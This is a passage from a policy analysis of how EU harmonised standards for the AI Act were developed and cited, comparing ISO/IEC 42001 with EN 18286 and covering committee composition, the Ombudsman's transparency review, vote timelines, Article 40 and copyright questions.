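But it does not justify a presumption of conformity, because the presumption would protect every company that follows the standard, including the least careful. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could assess the effect on group B, record it, decide that a repair would cost too much and still conform to the standard. Under the Act, an authority would then have to prove that this company had broken the law.

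EN 18286 reuses parts of the text of ISO/IEC 42001, but adapting the whole standard to the Act would have taken more than adding the missing requirements. The drafters would also have had to change the purpose of the management system and the meaning of risk, and the result would no longer have been an identical adoption.

The objection is much weaker for narrower technical standards. A method for measuring the accuracy of a language system can serve a company's interests and the Act equally well. The draft of EN 18286 lists two joint projects with ISO/IEC among the standards that support the Act, one on logging and one on evaluating language systems.

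### Who writes the standards

Civil-society groups also distrust the international standards because they worry that large companies write them and that workers, consumers and people affected by AI have little say. This concern is more serious than usual under the AI Act because, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the EU had never before used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

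Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. He added that many participants prefer standards that describe best practice over standards with enforceable requirements. This fits the industry groups' requests for alignment, although a company can want one set of rules to save money without wanting weak rules.

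Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for people who said they took part in JTC 21 and found 143. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee.

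The count is incomplete. The Commission said in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, and those who advertise their work online may differ from the rest. But the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

By contrast, its later reply to the Ombudsman cited a JTC 21 questionnaire, launched in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The committee's membership may have changed, but the categories may also explain the difference, since an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check them.

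A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. But Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association for smaller companies, leads the working group that drafts the standards on quality management and risk management.

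These criticisms apply to JTC 21, so they do not show that standards written in Europe are better. One expert said the reason for working in Europe instead of at ISO was "to have only Europeans in the room", but recalled meetings with no other European present. Corporate Europe Observatory suggested, in its questions to the Commission, that small companies, academics and civil society have even less representation at ISO, but it gave no comparable count for SC 42.

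In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It based its case partly on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law.

The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so those rulings do not give the public access to drafts and minutes. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems, whose expertise JTC 21 needs. That is a reasonable objection to excluding the companies, but it does not justify hiding which experts work for them.

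The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first, and in a letter of 30 April she asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency (Anjinho, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to bring in more civil society groups.

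Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The safeguards that the Ombudsman accepted apply wherever a standard was written. The Commission would review an adopted ISO/IEC text before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state could object to the citation afterwards. Writing the standard in JTC 21 gives the EU more influence during drafting, because Commission officials attend the meetings and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on who takes part.

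## What was decided in 2025 and 2026, and what it shows

In autumn 2025, JTC 21 submitted two management standards, the unchanged text of ISO/IEC 42001 and its own draft of EN 18286, to the national standards bodies. By October 2026 both were European standards, but the European Commission had cited only EN 18286.

### The decision to speed up the work

CEN and CENELEC first changed their procedures because the standards for the AI Act were late. On 30 September 2025, their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects that did not serve the Commission's standardisation request, ETUC reported. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through enquiry and the working groups have dealt with the comments.

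Two weeks later the boards agreed on the package that created the small drafting group. The package also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC explained that JTC 21 would then address the comments in the next version. The Commission could therefore have cited a standard while its drafters were still working through objections to it.

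Some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and JTC 21's chair wrote an implementation plan that took those concerns into account. When a small group of already active experts writes the drafts, everyone else does less of the writing. JTC 21 had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in spring 2025. But the working groups could still comment on each draft, and the national bodies still had to vote on it.

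### ISO/IEC 42001 becomes a European standard

The enquiry on ISO/IEC 42001 opened on 20 November 2025, according to CEN, and ran until 12 February 2026. It went ahead despite the pause on new projects, presumably because JTC 21 had registered this project earlier. The European edition is dated 18 March, only five weeks after the enquiry closed. That timing fits the usual procedure for a finished international text, which needs no formal vote.

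The national bodies knew what they were voting on. While the enquiry was open, ETUC wrote in its newsletter on JTC 21 that ISO/IEC 42001 was "not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act" and named EN 18286 as the candidate instead. The newsletter is not an official JTC 21 statement, but the Commission had also found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

The vote is therefore good evidence that European standards bodies find ISO/IEC 42001 useful, but it gives little indication of whether they think the standard meets the Act, because they were not asked about that.

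### EN 18286 fails its first vote

The working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry opened on 30 October. The draft failed the enquiry, which closed in January 2026.

CEN and CENELEC approve a draft only if at least 55 percent of the members who vote are in favour and those members' countries contain at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions do not count. The draft missed both thresholds and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC.

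ETUC reported only the overall result, and a national body could have rejected the draft for being too demanding or too vague, so the result is not evidence of support for ISO/IEC 42001. It does show that agreement among the experts in JTC 21 does not reliably predict what the national bodies will accept.

The failed vote also ruled out direct publication. The project editor proposed a response to every comment, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March for those who wanted a response reconsidered. A formal vote followed and closed on 11 June, according to CEN's catalogue. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June, and Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July.

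This was slower than the boards had hoped, but the drafters had to deal with the comments before publication. If the draft had narrowly passed in January, they could have left many of the same comments for a second edition.

### The citation and a gap in Article 40

The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, published by the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced this on 19 October and describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI systems.

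The benefit a provider gains from the citation is less certain. Under Article 40(1) of the Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, high-risk systems that conform to a cited standard are presumed to meet "the requirements set out in Section 2 of this Chapter". Section 2 covers requirements for the AI system itself, such as data quality, logging and human oversight. The duty to have a quality management system comes from Article 17, which is in Section 3 with the provider's other obligations. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

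The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not close this gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds a paragraph to Article 40(2) directing the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other EU product laws together. The new paragraph refers to a presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations in "Sections 2 and 3". The lawmakers evidently believed that a standard could create a presumption for Section 3, but they did not change Article 40(1), the source of the presumption.

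The broader reading is probably better. The Commission requested a standard for Article 17, reviewed it and cited it, and most of that work would be pointless if the citation had no effect on Article 17. An authority could still argue for the literal reading, but a dispute is unlikely before December 2027, when Article 17 starts to apply.

If the literal reading prevailed, EN 18286 would be strong evidence of compliance but would not shift the burden of proof. It would have the same formal status as ISO/IEC 42001, with the advantage of covering more of Article 17.

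The difference between the two sections also matters to manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), these manufacturers can use this option only if they have also applied harmonised standards covering all the requirements in Section 2, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. An ISO/IEC standard that the Commission has not cited would not count. EN 18286 would not be enough either, so these manufacturers need the standards that JTC 21 has yet to finish.

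Citation will also influence later standards, because under the European Union's regulation the new joint standards should be based on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal. A future standard on AI in medical devices, for example, could start from EN 18286 and would then draw on ISO/IEC 42001 mainly through the passages that EN 18286 borrowed.

### Logging will test whether the Commission cites an SC 42 text

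The decision on ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open whether the Commission would cite a different SC 42 standard. The best test so far is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging. It describes and sets requirements for the capabilities an AI system needs to record events, and provides a common model for the information recorded. The Commission's objection to ISO/IEC 42001 should matter less for such a technical subject.

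SC 42 leads the project, and JTC 21 has developed the European version in parallel. ISO registered the draft in September 2025, and national bodies had until 10 February 2026 to vote on it. ETUC wrote that the standard should support Article 12, on record keeping, "at least in part", if the Commission assesses it positively. JTC 21 therefore intended this standard to support the Act from the start, unlike ISO/IEC 42001.

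JTC 21 has also been writing a European standard on the same subject. In February 2026 this draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the working group had sent it to the Commission for review before the enquiry. By July JTC 21 had split it up. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists prEN 18229-1 as covering only logging, with transparency and human oversight in separate parts. The fact sheet also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as still under development.

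The split could help the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, if the shorter European text requires companies to use it, or make it less important if the European text sets all the requirements itself.

If the Commission cites ISO/IEC 24970, or a European standard that requires its use, that would confirm that it judges standards by their content. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the Commission might have found a specific fault in the text, or it might prefer European standards even for technical subjects where the two sides' aims hardly differ.

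A second test may come from ISO/IEC 23282, which covers ways of measuring how accurately AI systems process language. SC 42 also leads that project. ETUC reported in February that the draft had been approved with comments, but this standard, too, was still under development in July.

### Would adopting international standards have been faster?

Industry groups expected adoption to save time, and the dates support that expectation for the procedural steps. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* traces EN 18286 to the Commission's first request in May 2023.

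| Stage | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's request to the European standard | No request for this text | About 38 months |
| From the start of the enquiry to the European standard | About 4 months | About 8 months |
| From the European standard to citation | Not intended for citation | About 3 months |

The four months for ISO/IEC 42001 do not include the several years SC 42 spent writing the standard before ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. Writing a management standard by consensus was slow in both committees.

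Europe also waited more than two years after that publication to adopt the text. If JTC 21 had started the enquiry at once and taken the same four months, ISO/IEC 42001 could have been a European standard by about April 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. Companies that wanted a common European text would have had one much sooner, but early adoption would not have replaced the work on EN 18286, because they would still have had no standard that the Commission accepted for Article 17.

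A formal modification might have saved some of that work by letting the drafters start from the international text and change it. It is hard to say how much time this would have saved, and the January vote suggests that the material added for the Act would have been contentious either way.

SC 42 had no finished standard on several other subjects, so Europe could not have saved time by adopting one. In July 2026, SC 42's standards on logging and human oversight were still under development, as were the European drafts. The SC 42 text on human oversight is also only guidance.

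SC 42 was further ahead on data quality, robustness and transparency, where it had already published standards. The case for adopting ISO/IEC standards to save time is stronger on these topics, at least where the content fits the Act.

### More time for companies

The EU responded to the late standards mainly by postponing the rules. Its regulation moved the date for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The two main reasons given in the regulation are that standards and other guidance were late, and that the national authorities that will enforce the Act were late too.

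The postponement gave industry much of what it had asked for. Bitkom wanted 24 more months, and companies got 16 for the first group of systems and 12 for the second. The delay also made it less urgent to adopt international standards as a stopgap.

Whether the extra time is enough depends on the remaining standards. EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard about thirteen and a half months before December 2027, slightly more than the 12-month minimum for implementing a standard cited in earlier studies. There will be less time to implement the others. In July 2026, JTC 21 was still developing its standards on risk management, datasets, bias and cybersecurity, among others.

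CEN and CENELEC aim to have the delayed standards ready by the end of 2026. If they publish them on 31 December and the Commission again takes three months to cite them, the citation will come in early April 2027, about eight months before the first deadline. This is a rough estimate from a single case, and a longer legal review or another failed vote would leave companies less time.

The risk management standard is the most important one still missing, because a provider needs a risk management system that complies with Article 9 to get the full benefit of EN 18286. JTC 21 finished a draft of the standard in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. Companies can start building their quality management systems now, but there is no final European standard yet for deciding which risks to people are acceptable.

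### What it costs to follow both standards

The evidence on duplication describes how far the two standards overlap, without putting a price on the difference.

In a webinar, the British standards body BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 and found much the same gaps as the annex to the draft EN 18286. It said ISO/IEC 42001 helps only partly with data management and with the design and testing of each AI system, because a company can choose which of the standard's controls to apply. BSI concluded that EN 18286 is a layer for the Act's purposes and "not a replacement for 42001". BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if companies use both.

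The draft is also meant to limit duplication. According to CEN's enquiry text, a provider can build the new requirements into its existing processes instead of maintaining a separate quality management system. A company could therefore keep one procedure for training staff and one for controlling documents, and add the missing legal duties. Much of the cost would come from the new work that Article 17 requires, which the company would have to do under any standard.

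The company would still have to compare two texts with different definitions of risk, keep up with revisions to each and explain to auditors which document applies. If its customers want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it would also have to pay for that audit. It will often not need a second outside audit for the Act, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses in which outside assessors have a role. A company that makes hiring software, for example, can assess itself.

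EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 also covers organisations that only use them, so not every company needs both. A bank that buys all its AI from suppliers might want ISO/IEC 42001 certification but would have little reason to follow EN 18286. A start-up that sells one high-risk system in Europe might follow EN 18286 and not seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

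The July 2026 amendments allow all small and medium-sized enterprises that have no partner or linked companies to meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way. Previously, only the very smallest firms could do this. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts companies can simplify.

The other amendments on duplication mostly deal with overlaps between EU laws. A medical device maker, for example, can include the AI Act's requirements in the quality management system it already needs under medical device law, and the Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. These changes do little for a software company whose only other framework is ISO/IEC 42001. That company has to rely on the comparison annex in EN 18286 and its own judgement.

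### Who may read a cited standard

ISO and IEC have their own reason to be careful about citation, since they own the copyright in their standards and earn money by selling copies. A citation can weaken that business, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 5 March 2024 (case C-588/21 P) that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The Court annulled the refusal because people have an overriding interest in being able to read rules that affect their legal position. It did not rule that harmonised standards have no copyright, so the judgment gives people access to the texts but not the right to republish them.

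At the end of 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the EU's General Court, objecting to public access to harmonised standards that contain their texts.

The ruling affects adoption and citation differently. ISO/IEC 42001 has been adopted as a European standard, but the Commission has not cited it. By the Commission's account it is therefore not part of EU law, and the standards bodies can keep selling it. If the Commission cited an unchanged SC 42 standard, anyone could ask the Commission for the text, and ISO and IEC might then lose sales of it worldwide. Citing a European standard such as EN 18286 would expose only those passages of ISO and IEC text that it borrows.

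This gives ISO and IEC a financial reason to prefer adoption without citation, even though their members' companies might gain from a presumption of conformity. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of its content, so the financial reason does not explain that decision. It could matter more for ISO/IEC 24970, whose content may well fit the Act.

A cited European standard that requires the use of an ISO/IEC standard might not avoid the problem. A company could not follow the European standard without reading the international one, so the Court's reasoning about access to the law might extend to both. If it did not, the company could read the European text for free but would still have to buy the ISO/IEC standard, which contains the technical requirements.
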